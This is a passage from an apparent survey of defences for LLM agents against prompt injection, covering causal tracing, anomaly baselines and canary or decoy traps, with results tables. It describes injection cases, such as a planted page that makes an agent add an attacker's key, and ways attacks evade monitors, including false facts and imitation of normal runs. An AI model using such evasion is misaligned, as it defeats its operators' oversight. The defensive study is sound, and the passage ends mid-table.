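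After an alarm, AgentSentry lets the agent continue from the cleaned content. In tests on office tasks with Qwen3-Max, agents under attack finished 92% of user tasks this way, compared with 55% when AgentSentry ended the run at each alarm. No attack succeeded in either case.

Zhang and colleagues compared several methods on the 949 attacks and 97 clean tasks in a recent version of AgentDojo. Two of the methods also trace a call to its cause. AttriGuard reruns the agent with the instructions in its tool results weakened, and blocks any call the agent doesn't repeat. CausalArmor checks whether a passage influenced a sensitive call more than the user's request did, and if so, cleans the passage. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, with the attack columns averaged over three kinds of attack.

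| Defence | Attack success | User tasks completed under attack | Clean tasks completed | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.2% | 50.4% | 78.4% | 0% |
| MELON | 1.0% | 30.3% | 56.7% | 23.7% |
| CausalArmor | 12.2% | 55.9% | 71.1% | 57.7% |
| AttriGuard | 4.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | 25.8% |
| AgentSentry | 0% | 74.1% | 76.3% | 2.1% |

AgentSentry also stopped every attack on GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max, where it flagged 5.2% and 4.1% of clean runs. The false-alarm rates are based on two to five flagged runs per model, and the true rate for GPT-3.5-turbo could be as high as 12%. Even with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, if one run in 1,000 contained an attack, only about 5% of alarms would be correct. A false alarm does less harm with AgentSentry than with MELON because the agent usually keeps working. AgentSentry's main drawback is the extra computation. On clean runs, it increased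 the average time from 17 to 38 seconds and used two and a half times as many tokens.

Most AgentDojo attacks act soon after the agent reads them, so the researchers built 96 longer attacks in which the harm came later. Of these, 11 succeeded against AgentSentry, which also intervened in 9 of 96 matching clean runs. In half of the attacks, the agent gathered more data than the user had asked for and sent it to the recipient the user had named, so no single call looked wrong. AgentSentry let through 7 of these 48 attacks, compared with 43 when the researchers switched off the three-point trend. This is good evidence that following causes over several turns helps.

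They also wrote 36 variations designed to defeat particular parts of AgentSentry. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, two got past AgentSentry. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 1% to 33%. The attacker also didn't revise the text after failures. Both successful attacks stated a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so there was no instruction for AgentSentry to remove. The refund attack also relied on a false fact. A monitor that can trace a call to a statement may still be unable to tell whether the statement is true.

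### Rebuilding an attack from the logs

When a harmful call gets past these checks, *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from one suspicious call and reconstructs the attack from the agent's logs. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to download some software and upload it to a code repository. An instruction planted on the download page makes the agent add an attacker's access key to the user's account and later clear its own memory. An auditor notices only the cleared memory, but the reconstruction traces it back to the added key, which the user can then revoke.

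AgentTracer first finds the user request that preceded the suspicious call and discards the rest of the log. It then builds a graph from the agent's recorded reasoning, linking each call to the page, email or file that prompted it. The graph can connect two malicious calls that share no data, even when legitimate calls came between them.

AgentTracer then works out what the request permitted. Users leave out most of the detail, so it adds general knowledge about each type of operation, for example that an agent must find and read a file before sending it. It checks each call's action, target and conditions against these permissions. Finally, it traces any unauthorised calls back to their source. If the source is outside content, AgentTracer reports an injection and identifies the log line where that content came in. Otherwise, the agent may have made a mistake.

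For the main test, Yao and colleagues took 300 logs of successful attacks from AgentDyn and 300 from InjecAgent. They mixed these with five months of ordinary logs from the coding agent Codex, containing 1,800 requests and 9,000 tool calls.

| Result | AgentDyn | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks recognised as injections | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Entry point identified exactly | 93.3% | 95.0% |
| Malicious calls recovered | 89.2% | 91.3% |
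| Recovered calls that were malicious | 91.1% | 96.0% |

In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, AgentTracer found the entry point in 94%. Codex, asked to investigate the logs directly, found it in 70%, and about half of the calls it listed were unrelated to the attack.

There is less evidence on false alarms. In 100 clean AgentDyn runs, AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate steps (3.5%) as unauthorised. It marked another 25 steps that the researchers judged to be real departures from the user's request, although no attacker was involved. The researchers didn't trace any of these steps back to a source, so the test doesn't show how often AgentTracer would wrongly attribute an innocent call to an injection. They also didn't test an attacker who tries to mislead the investigation.

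The method depends on detailed logs. When the researchers replaced the graph with a simple time order, which is roughly what remains when an agent doesn't record its reasoning, accuracy in finding the entry point fell from 91% to 74%. OpenTelemetry's default settings would record too little for the method to work. AgentTracer also can't start until a person or another detector has noticed a suspicious call.

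Tracing a tool call after it runs doesn't delay the agent. If the trace links the payroll email to message 3, the company can delete the message, check which other runs read it, revoke any access the attacker gained and warn the employees whose data leaked. The company may be able to restore a deleted file from a backup or ask a bank to recall a payment, but it can't undo the leak once the attacker has read the payroll file.

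### When the user delegates to a document

Suppose the user tells the invoice assistant to do whatever the accountant's message asks, and the message asks for the payroll file. The message causes the `send_email` call, and the user wants that call. Without the user's request, the model might well propose the same call from the message alone, so MELON would have the same evidence as in an attack. Methods that trace causes are most likely to fail on this kind of task, because the user has given the document the influence that these methods treat as suspicious.

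The later methods try to distinguish whether content influenced a tool call from whether the call is permitted. ActGuard instructs its verifier to accept workflow steps that the user's task needs. AgentSentry uses an audit prompt that excludes ordinary procedures from what counts as an attempt to take control. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentSentry can still delete steps that a legitimate task depends on.

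AgentTracer has the most explicit rule, which is that the agent may take instructions only from the document the user named. If the user says to configure a system using `standard.txt`, that file may supply the steps. If the file then refers to a spreadsheet, the agent may read data from the spreadsheet but may not take new instructions from it. This rule would allow the accountant's request and still mark instructions in an attached file as unauthorised.

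A forged message from the accountant would defeat this rule too, because AgentTracer would trace the payroll email to the correct passage and then find that the user had authorised it. AgentDyn includes some tasks with helpful third-party instructions, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues report separate false-alarm rates for those tasks.

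## Experiments on anomaly baselines learned from normal agent runs

An anomaly baseline describes an agent's normal runs, and a detector raises an alarm when a new run differs too much from it. The operator can build the baseline without examples of attacks, so the detector can in principle catch a kind of attack that nobody has seen before. As with the older system-call detectors, though, an unusual run isn't necessarily an attack.

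### A baseline for the invoice assistant

To build a baseline, an operator collects traces of runs that seem benign. If one of those runs contains an attack, the baseline includes the attack as normal behavior. The operator then turns each trace into features, such as the order of the tools, their arguments, the time between calls and the amount of data moved. A model fitted to these features scores each new run, and the detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

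The simplest useful model counts how often one step follows another. Suppose the operator has five benign traces of the invoice assistant. In four, the assistant searched the mailbox once, read some messages (two, three, three and four), and answered. In the fifth, it searched twice, read two messages and answered. After `read_email`, the next step was another `read_email` nine times, the final answer five times, and never `search_files` or `send_email`.

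Without an adjustment, the model would treat those two steps as impossible and give any run that contains one an infinite score. The operator therefore smooths the counts by adding one to each. Since five steps are possible at any point (four tools and the answer), the probability of step b after step a is

P(b | a) = (times b followed a + 1) / (times any step followed a + 5)

After `read_email`, another `read_email` has probability 10/19, and `search_files` has probability 1/19. A run's score is the sum of −ln P over its steps, so less likely steps raise it more.

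| Run | Steps | Total score | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week, three invoices | 5 | 3.6 | 0.71 |
| Poisoned week, with the payroll search and email | 7 | 8.6 | 1.22 |
| Busy week, twelve invoices, no attack | 14 | 9.3 | 0.67 |
| Busy week with the same attack | 16 | 14.3 | 0.90 |
| The benign trace with two searches | 5 | 4.6 | 0.92 |

The poisoned run scores well above the normal one, but the harmless busy week scores higher still, because every extra step adds to the total. Averaging over the steps fixes that, but when the attack happens in a busy week, twelve ordinary reads dilute its three unusual steps, and the run gets a lower average than one of the benign traces used to build the model. A detector could instead score each run by its most surprising step, which is the payroll search in both poisoned runs.

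No such choice helps when a legitimate run has the same tool calls as the attack. Suppose the user asks the assistant to read the week's three invoices, find the supplier's contract in the company's files and email it to the accountant. The assistant makes the same calls in the same order as in the poisoned week, so this run also scores 8.6. If the operator adds runs like it to the baseline, the attack's score falls too.

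The arguments of tool calls can distinguish the two runs when the order of the calls can't. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a different system from the AgentSentry described above, blocks calls that fall outside known legitimate executions. For each call it records, among other things, whether each argument came from the user's prompt, a trusted source or an untrusted one.

### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

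Conformal calibration sets the threshold from data. The operator puts aside n benign runs that played no part in fitting the model and scores them. For a new run with score s, the detector calculates

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p is at most ε, the false-alarm rate that the operator will accept. If the new run is benign and resembles the calibration runs, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores (leaving ties aside). The chance that it lands in the top share ε is therefore at most ε. This works even with a poor model, which will simply miss more attacks.

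Low false-alarm rates require many calibration runs. With 99 calibration runs and ε at 1%, the detector raises an alarm only when a run scores higher than all 99. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 runs, and the rate of 1 in 100,000 in Axelsson's scenario requires at least 99,999.

The bound is also an average over all benign runs. If one benign run in a hundred comes from a department with unusual requests, the detector can flag all of those runs and still stay within the 1% bound overall.

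The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling new benign runs together with the calibration runs would make no statistical difference. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested what happens when this condition fails, using classifiers that label prompts, rather than agent traces, as safe or unsafe. One experiment used a monitor for changes in traffic, which compares a classifier's recent scores with a fixed reference sample. It raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds a threshold.

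The monitor's false-alarm rate was 4.3% when the harmless prompts in the new traffic were similar to those in the reference sample. The rate rose to 23.4% when Leong fed it a mixture of harmless prompts from five kinds of public source, including code, creative writing and longer conversations, and fell to 2.6% after recalibration on that mixture. An operator could expect a similar rise in false alarms when a new department starts to use the invoice assistant, although Leong tested this on only one classifier and no agent.

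Leong also tested conformal prediction directly, using a method meant to output a set of labels that contained the true one 90% of the time. It did so 88% to 92% of the time on the original prompts, but only 18% to 40% of the time on paraphrased harmful prompts. These figures don't describe ordinary drift, because the test used an extreme shift from only harmless calibration prompts to only harmful ones.

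The usual fix, giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic, barely helped three of the four classifiers. The program that estimated the weights separated old from new examples perfectly, so it gave every old example the same minimum weight. Compressing the classifiers' internal representations to 32 numbers raised coverage from 56% to 89% for one classifier and from 69% to 90% for another, but Leong tested this on only one kind of shift. Collecting fresh benign runs and recalibrating seems safer.

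A monitor for changes in traffic can't replace an attack detector, because it would miss an attack on one run in a thousand. In one of Leong's simulations, the monitor detected 80% of the changes only once about a fifth of the prompts were of the new kind.

### TraceAegis and agents with a fixed workflow

A baseline that counts pairs of tools scores a harmless change of order as anomalous. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tried to learn which parts of the order matter. Their system uses the log of a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools that records each call's inputs and outputs. It doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning.

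One of the two agents used to test TraceAegis directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up the symptoms, analyses the description and then calls a tool for each relevant department. TraceAegis uses past runs to place each tool on a level. The symptom lookup is on the first level, the analysis is on the second, and the third holds the department tools, which the agent can call in any order. TraceAegis then splits each run into execution units, which are short paths down the levels. A run that calls orthopaedics and then psychiatry becomes two units, one for each department, and the reverse order gives the same two.

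A language model then summarises the units of each type as a behavioural rule. If past patients with knee pain and arm pain went to orthopaedics, the rule allows that referral for either complaint. TraceAegis first flags a new run if it contains any unit that has never occurred before. If all the units are familiar, it checks the conditions in the rules, so it raises an alarm if the agent sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic, even though the order of calls is normal.

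The second test agent submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, the researchers generated 1,300 benign runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs made calls in an unfamiliar order, and the other half made calls in a familiar order but with inconsistent contents. The table gives TraceAegis's results with five models. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall, for a test with equal numbers of benign and abnormal runs.

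| Model | Clinic: precision | Clinic: recall | Clinic: false positives | Purchasing: precision | Purchasing: recall | Purchasing: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.7% | 96.3% | 3% | 93.0% | 93.3% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.7% | 97.0% | 8% | 94.0% | 93.3% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 91.8% | 96.7% | 9% | 88.3% | 93.0% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 85.7% | 94.0% | 16% | 98.9% | 86.3% | 1% |
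| Gemma 3 27B | 72.2% | 93.3% | 36% | 76.7% | 71.3% | 22% |

Without TraceAegis, DeepSeek-V3's recall, the share of abnormal runs it caught, was only 78% in the clinic and 76% in purchasing, so the learned profile improves detection considerably. Most of the benefit comes from the levels. Removing them lowered precision with DeepSeek-V3 from 96.7% to 65.0%, because the rules then mixed several kinds of visit together.

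If one run in 1,000 were abnormal, instead of half, the same error rates with DeepSeek-V3 would mean that about 3% of alarms in the clinic and 1% in purchasing were correct. The benchmark also covers more than prompt injection, since some abnormal runs began with an improper user request or a tool error.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's production system for finding software vulnerabilities, while an internal team attacked it. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 planted departures from the normal sequence (94.3%). In one attack, a poisoned configuration file made the agent write its report before it had verified its findings. This test is better evidence than one in a simulated clinic, but it measured only detection. The false-alarm rate during months of ordinary work could be quite different.

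### LumiMAS, Skynet and events below the tool call

The order of tool calls doesn't show how long a run took, how much text the model produced or what that text was about. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) builds a detector from such features for multi-agent systems, where several agents share a task and exchange messages. Its logging layer records when each agent starts and finishes, every model call and every tool call.

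The detector relies on autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress their input and then try to rebuild it. For features x, an encoder f and a decoder g, the score is the reconstruction error

error = distance(x, g(f(x)))

An autoencoder trained on normal logs should reconstruct a normal run well and an unfamiliar one badly. LumiMAS uses one autoencoder for execution features, such as duration, token counts and the number of tools used, and another for the meaning of the agents' written output. A third combines the compressed versions of both. An injection that traps the agents in a loop would disturb the execution features. The payroll email adds only two calls, so text about payroll in the agents' output would probably be a better clue than the execution features.

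As with an input filter, a higher threshold on the reconstruction error means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. Solomon and colleagues add a language model that examines each flagged log and can classify it as benign. That allows a lower threshold, but the system misses an attack whenever the model dismisses a correct alarm. The model also reads logs that may contain the attacker's text.

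Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*, also train only on benign runs. They turn each run into a graph whose links show data passing from one step to another and work delegated from one agent to another. Benign behaviour takes several forms, so Skynet stores several typical patterns and scores a run by its distance from the nearest one. The researchers report high recall on three benchmarks with a false-positive rate below 1%.

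That rate may not be reliable. Skynet's threshold comes from the scores of its own training runs, which may be lower than those of new benign runs, so the conformal guarantee doesn't strictly apply. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, which audited eleven evaluations of trace detectors, also notes that Skynet's benign and attack runs came from different sources. A detector can then score well by recognising which dataset a run came from. Some other results are far worse. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a classifier trained on 35,000 synthetic OpenTelemetry traces that flagged 66.7% of benign data.

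Skynet also takes in system-level events, namely retries, errors, timeouts and the decisions of a sandbox (a restricted environment for running code). At a lower level, an operator can record which processes a tool starts, which files those processes open and which servers they contact. In another attack on the vulnerability-finding agent, the attackers replaced a link to legitimate code with a script that opened an outside connection. The agent still called its usual verification tool, but a log of network connections would have shown an unfamiliar destination. The same log would be little help in detecting the attack on the invoice assistant, because the payroll email and a legitimate one leave through the same mail server.

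### Drift

An agent's normal behavior changes whenever the operator updates its model. Suppose a new version of the invoice assistant searches the mailbox again before it reads each of the three messages. With the counts from the five old traces, this harmless run scores 9.4 in total and 1.34 per step, both higher than the poisoned run's scores. Every run would raise an alarm until the operator built a new baseline.

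*What Standard Evaluations Hide* measured a similar effect from new tools. It trained detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent runs. These detectors learned from labelled attacks as well as benign runs, so they aren't pure baselines, but they use the same kinds of feature. The paper then hid tool names at test time to simulate new tools. When every tool was unfamiliar, the false-positive rate of a simple statistical model rose from 19% to 66%. The rate for a neural network that reads the sequence of calls rose from 4.5% to 74%, because it had never learned how to handle an unknown tool.

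Hiding some tool names at random during training largely prevented this. The false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7%, but the network still became worse at ranking attacks above benign runs.

Another remedy is to reset the threshold using recent traffic so that the detector raises as many alarms as before. In a test with 200 unlabelled runs from a new field of work, such as medicine or coding, this lowered the simple model's average false-positive rate from 50–72% across the fields to 22–31%. But a new threshold doesn't make the scores more informative, and if 2% of those runs were attacks, the neural network would catch only 12% to 27% of them.

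Detectors did even worse when moved to a different setting. None of those trained on AgentDrift beat chance on recorded AgentDojo runs, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo. The detectors had partly learned incidental patterns in their training data. In AgentDrift, for instance, the text "2026" appears in 74% of benign training runs and 5% of attacked ones. AlignmentCheck, the judge that compares actions with the user's request, was trained on neither dataset and reached 0.93.

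Zhang, Yu and colleagues suggest that operators can reuse a detector like theirs across agent platforms without retraining. The failed transfer doesn't refute this, because the designs differ, but it is a good reason to test a detector on local runs first.

Frequent baseline updates can make attacks harder to detect. Leong recommends a rolling reference window for long deployments, in which recent traffic replaces old. If an attacker's runs go unnoticed, they enter the window and make the next attack look more normal. In TraceAegis, new runs can add relations between tools to the profile but never remove any, so a sequence that was normal two versions ago stays acceptable even if only an attacker would now use it. An operator can limit both problems by keeping a separate baseline for each version of the agent and reviewing runs before adding them.

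### Attackers who imitate normal runs

Wagner and Soto showed that attacks can evade system-call detectors by imitating normal behavior, and the same might be true of all these methods. Only one of the eleven evaluations in the audit tested attackers who adapt to the detector. The detection rates from the other ten, including the evaluations of TraceAegis and Skynet, apply only to attacks that made no attempt to look normal to the detector.

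The exception is *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026), which describes Praetor, a firewall for agents with structured workflows. Praetor represents benign runs as an automaton, a map of states and the permitted moves between them, and also checks the arguments of each call. One evaluation is weak evidence for a whole class of defences, and Dang took the benign runs and the attacks from different benchmarks.

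The AgentDrift detectors illustrate how fragile learned features can be. The researchers changed one superficial property of the planted content, which any attacker controls, without otherwise optimising the attack. The detection rate fell from 77% to 3% for the simple model, from 68% to zero for the neural network, and from 80% to 53% for a third detector that also reads the text of each step. The researchers didn't check whether the altered injections would still fool an agent. On AgentDojo, the same change slightly raised the simple model's detection rate, which suggests that the feature was a quirk of the AgentDrift data.

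Some attacks can escape detection without imitating normal runs. A false total in the invoice assistant's answer leaves the score at 3.6, and a baseline built on tool order would probably miss the refund attack too. Features such as the amount refunded per customer might reveal the refund attack, but only if legitimate refunds rarely look similar.

### Narrow agents and general assistants

Baselines suit agents that do the same few jobs repeatedly. Both of TraceAegis's benchmark agents follow a fixed workflow, and Dang limits Praetor to structured workflows. An operator of such an agent can collect enough benign runs to cover nearly everything it does. Conformal calibration is also useful for these agents, because next month's runs will probably resemble this month's.

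Agent runs may be more regular than they look. *Automata from Agent Traces* compresses the runs in each of twelve public datasets into a state machine with between 7 and 43 states. On runs not used to build them, the machines scored at least 0.997 out of 1 for fitness, a measure of how well they reproduce the runs. This suggests they would raise few false alarms on new runs of the same kind. They could still miss attacks, because a machine permissive enough to accept every normal run may also accept many poisoned ones.

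A general assistant is harder to profile because its tasks may range from writing code to booking travel, and one command-line tool can do thousands of different things under a single name. The operator can group runs by type of task and build a baseline for each group, much as Skynet stores several normal patterns, but each group then has fewer calibration runs. New requests that fit none of the groups will also keep arriving.

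Baselines work best for narrow agents, but permission rules for these agents are also easy to write, and they need no training data or threshold. A baseline is more useful for quantities whose limits are hard to set in advance, such as how many messages an assistant normally reads or how many refunds an agent issues in a day. For a narrow agent, it makes sense to enforce the rules and use the baseline to choose which permitted runs a person should review.

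## Experiments on canary tokens and decoy tools

Unlike anomaly baselines, canary tokens and decoy tools don't require an operator to learn what the agent normally does, because no legitimate task uses them. In theory they raise very few false alarms but miss every attack that never touches them. The experiments confirm that canaries miss many attacks. They also include a false alarm that the theory doesn't account for, in which an uncompromised agent triggered one.

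### Four devices and their alarms

People use the word "canary" for several devices, and an alarm means something different for each.

| Device | Where the operator puts it | What an alarm shows |
|---|---|---|
| Secret string | In the agent's standing instructions | The model repeated text it should keep private |
| Planted credential or document | Among the real ones | Someone, or some agent, used, copied or sent it |
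| Decoy tool | In the agent's list of tools | The agent chose a call that no task needs |
| Test question with a known answer | In the session, or in a separate call to a model | Something changed how the model answers |

None of these alarms proves that an injection took place. A curious user can talk a model into repeating its instructions. If a text disrupts the model's answer to a test question, that shows the text can influence the model, but it doesn't show that the agent has done any harm.

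The operator of the invoice assistant could plant a fake payroll file and add a decoy tool called `export_all_records`. In the poisoned run, the search for "payroll" would return three files instead of two. A monitor that compares the arguments of `send_email` with a list of canaries could stop the message at step 7 if the assistant attached the fake file, but the email would go out without an alarm if it attached a real one. The decoy tool would raise no alarm either way, because the attack needs only `search_files` and `send_email`, which the assistant already has. The refund attack would probably go undetected by all four devices, since it used genuine orders and a genuine tool.

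### Hijacked agents and outside attackers

Most research on deceiving AI agents concerns a different problem, in which an attacker uses their own agent to break into someone else's computers. The usual defence is a honeypot, a fake system that exists only to attract intruders. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) dates honeypots for language-model agents to late 2024, when two groups independently built ones that use prompt injection to make the attacking agent reveal or sabotage itself. The paper's own traps correctly identified the model behind an attack, out of 15 candidates, about 90% of the time.

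A honeypot's defender sees only the requests and commands that reach it, while the attacker writes the agent's whole prompt and can warn the agent about traps. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) found that attack agents recognised 97% of honeypots when their prompt explained the known signs of one, and 19% when it did not.

With a hijacked agent, the positions are nearly reversed. The operator chooses the agent's tools, records every call and can stop one before it runs, while the attacker controls only some planted text. The 97% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a decoy would work in the invoice assistant. False alarms are a bigger concern there, because a decoy tool is available to the agent in every run, even when it hasn't been hijacked, while honest users have no reason to visit a honeypot.

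### Secret strings in prompts and documents

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) credits Rebuff, an open-source project from 2023, with popularising canary tokens in system prompts. Rebuff adds a random string to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, and searches every response for that string. If the string appears, the model has leaked its instructions.

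This depends on the model copying the string along with everything else. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) tested the canary checks in Rebuff and in a similar tool, Vigil. Neither tool's default version detected any of the prompt leaks. A modified version of Vigil's check, meant to make the model repeat the string at the start of any leak, also detected none. Rebuff wraps its string in markers like those of a comment in a web page, so a model might treat the string as formatting and leave it out.

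The same study suggests searching responses for the instructions themselves. This takes more computing, since both texts can run to thousands of characters, but it works even if the model leaves the canary string out of its response. Neither search finds instructions that the model leaks in a form other than plain text.

A string can also protect a collection of documents. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) describes CanaryRAG, which watches for canary strings in the output of a system that looks up documents and answers from them. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and a canary may take several tokens, so CanaryRAG collects the output in buffers of up to L tokens, with L at least the length of the longest canary. Each check covers the current buffer and the one before it:

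Wᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ followed by Bᵢ

When the buffers are full, a canary that starts in one and ends in the next still falls within a single window, so the system can detect the leak while the model is still writing, before the user has received the full answer.

Both methods search only the model's answers, so neither would notice the payroll email.

### The odds of stealing a planted credential

For an agent that holds passwords or access keys, the operator can plant fake ones among them. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a formula for how often this catches a thief. Suppose the model can read m real credentials and k planted ones, and planted text makes it leak one of them. If the attacker can't tell them apart and picks at random, the leaked credential is a planted one with probability k/(m + k). If the detector misses a leaked canary with probability b, then

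probability of detection = k/(m + k) × (1 − b)

With two real credentials, eight planted ones and a miss rate of 5%, the probability of detecting a leak of one credential is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. Sixteen planted credentials would raise it to 84%, but adding more could never raise it above 95%, because the detector misses 5% of leaked canaries. If the agent leaks two of the original ten credentials and the detector's misses are independent, the probability rises from 76% to 96%.

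The formula's weak point is its assumption that the agent chooses a credential at random. An agent has to know which credential opens the database, and an attacker can use anything in the agent's context that identifies the working one. If the attacker directs the agent to that credential, the agent never touches a planted one, and the probability of detection falls from 76% to zero no matter how many the operator has planted. Chauhan and Revankar call the formula "a simple modeling assumption, not a security theorem" and treat such clues as a deployment error.

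In the prototype, the program that runs the tools keeps the real credentials in a labelled store, and nothing in the text the model sees marks which strings are real. An operator could go further and keep every real credential out of the model's view (m = 0). Any credential the agent leaks from its context is then a canary, which is useless to the thief. In that case, withholding the real credentials prevents the theft, and the canaries only help detect the attempt.

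Planted credentials also have to look real. Chauhan and Revankar count how often each character follows another in real credentials of each format, add random noise so that no single credential has much influence on the counts, and generate new strings from the noisy counts. They then check whether statistical tests and a small neural network can tell the new strings from real ones. Even if these methods can't, a better test might be able to.

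With these canaries, their detector reached a precision and recall of 1.000. Setting the threshold by conformal calibration changed neither figure. They describe the test only as a "small scenario set" and don't give the number of scenarios. That number matters because with no misses in 20 cases, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, while with none in 1,000 it could be at most about 0.3%.

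Their larger tests had much worse results. A detector that searches the agent's output for canaries had no false positives on 1,000 benign prompts, but it caught only 30% of single-turn attacks. It caught only three (6%) of 50 synthetic 20-turn conversations in which the attacker extracted a little in each of four to eight turns. Many of the misses probably came from leaks that contained no exact copy of a canary.

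The researchers' other monitors did better. One estimates how much each answer reveals about the secrets and intervenes when the running total reaches a limit. It caught 90% of the 50 conversations, after nine turns on average, and blocked no benign ones. It missed conversations in which the attacker extracted something early and then stopped. Another monitor, a probe on the model's activations, requires access to the model's internals. It caught 88% of the single-turn attacks and flagged 1.5% of benign prompts. The full system caught 94% and flagged 1.8%. Chauhan and Revankar warn that such high scores need independent replication.

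They also left out credentials leaked through tool-call arguments, which they call a severe blind spot. For an agent, this is the most important leak path, as the payroll email shows. They recommend searching the arguments for canaries before each call runs. That should be easy to add, but they didn't test it.

### Traps on the attacker's path and beside it

A canary can detect a theft without preventing it, and few studies separate detection from prevention. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) did so with a mock record-storage service that had one deliberate flaw, a debugging page that displayed the real access key. The attackers were small language models running on a local computer. Because they were outside attackers rather than hijacked assistants, the results apply only indirectly to the invoice assistant.

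In the first of four studies, a model with 9.7 billion parameters attacked the service once with no decoys, once with fixed decoys and once with decoys designed to waste its time. The decoys included a backup file with a planted key and an old-looking internal interface. The model ignored all of them, and in both sessions with decoys it read the real key on the debugging page and exported the records in six requests. With no decoys, it also found the key but ran out of time looking for the right address. One session per setting is too few to estimate a rate, but the results show that an agent with a working route to its goal may have no reason to explore.

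Ghifiardi then moved the bait to where the attacker had to look. This second study used a 4-billion-parameter model to compare three versions of the service, with 20 sessions each.

| Version | Debugging page | Records stolen | Attacker's access revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Shows the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened, with canary | Shows a planted key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

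Removing the leak stopped every theft in the hardened versions both with and without the canary, so the canary had nothing left to prevent. Ghifiardi paired each undefended session with a defended one. If the defence had made no difference, the chance of all 20 pairs differing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about two in a million. But with only 20 sessions for each hardened version, the true theft rate in either could be as high as 16%, so the study couldn't have detected a small preventive benefit from the canary.

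The canary identified the attacker in 19 sessions, in which the model used the planted key and the service revoked the model's access for 15 minutes. In the remaining session, the model read the planted key but tried a different, invalid one, then ran out of turns. A hardened service without a canary would have given the operator no comparable signal, and the attacker could have kept searching for another flaw.

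The third study tested the response on Google Cloud, with an alarm from OpenCanary, a widely available honeypot program. The attacker held a valid access token, so only the alarm could stop it. The service refused the attacker's next export within 303 milliseconds of when the attacker began logging in to the honeypot, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. All 14 checks passed, including tests with forged and replayed alarms. An earlier version took 266 milliseconds. Each time is a single measurement, and the service was not under realistic load.

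In the fourth study, groups of agents attacked the service while one legitimate agent also used it. In one run, three of the five attackers used the planted key and lost their access 39 to 59 seconds after the service showed them the key. The service refused their 58 later requests, and the other agents kept their access. No attacker stole any records in this run, but the defence wasn't the only reason, because all 90 export attempts went to an address that didn't exist.

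In another run, the legitimate agent, running on the 4-billion-parameter model, caused the false alarm. It had the correct key in its prompt, but it opened the debugging page, used the key it found there instead and lost its access. In the run with the three captured attackers, the legitimate agent ran on the larger model and saw the bait but did not use it. Two runs are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and a stronger model might be less easily distracted. Ghifiardi concludes that operators should treat use of the bait as strong but not conclusive evidence, and respond in ways they can easily reverse.

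### The claim of perfect precision for decoy tools

The open-source detector prompt-shield includes decoy tools that do nothing, with names such as `admin_shell` and `system_key_dump`. Munirathinam makes the much stronger claim that any call to one is a confirmed injection "with one hundred percent precision", because no benign request leads an agent to call them.

No measurement supports this argument. The evidence for the detector is 20 unit tests, which check that the code recognises a decoy call in the formats that different agent programs use. Munirathinam left the detector out of the benchmark tests, which used text samples without tool calls, so nobody counted how often honest agents call the decoys.

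Ghifiardi's false alarm weakens Munirathinam's argument but doesn't refute it, because the bait was a key rather than a tool and the model was small. The argument depends on honest agents leaving bait alone, and this one took it even though it already had what it needed. The same could happen with a decoy tool, since a decoy has to look useful to attract a hijacked agent, and that also makes it attractive to an honest agent that is stuck. For example, an agent asked to repair a file it has no permission to change might try `admin_shell`.

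The detector has a second mode, which raises an alarm when incoming text merely mentions a decoy's name. In this mode it is an input filter, and a security bulletin about the detector would set it off.

Even a low false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. In the earlier example, a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, ten of them malicious. Suppose a decoy catches five of the ten, and uncompromised agents call it by mistake once in 100,000 calls. The company gets five true alarms and about ten false ones a day, a precision of 33%. That is far better than the classifier's 0.2%, and two false alarms for each true one are manageable. An operator can measure the false-alarm rate by running the decoys silently at first. About 300,000 benign calls, none of them to a decoy, would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000.

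There is better evidence on whether decoys catch hijacked agents. *AgentShield* (2026) puts fake tools in the defender's own agent and adds two more layers of defence, including a check on the arguments of tool calls. The evaluation used 48 attacks designed to avoid detection. In some, the attacker knew only that a defence existed; in others, the attacker knew the names of the fake tools or all three layers. The evaluation ran each attack three times in each of three languages on each of four models, for a total of 1,728 runs.

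| Agent's model | Successful attacks | Attacks that escaped detection |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 0 |
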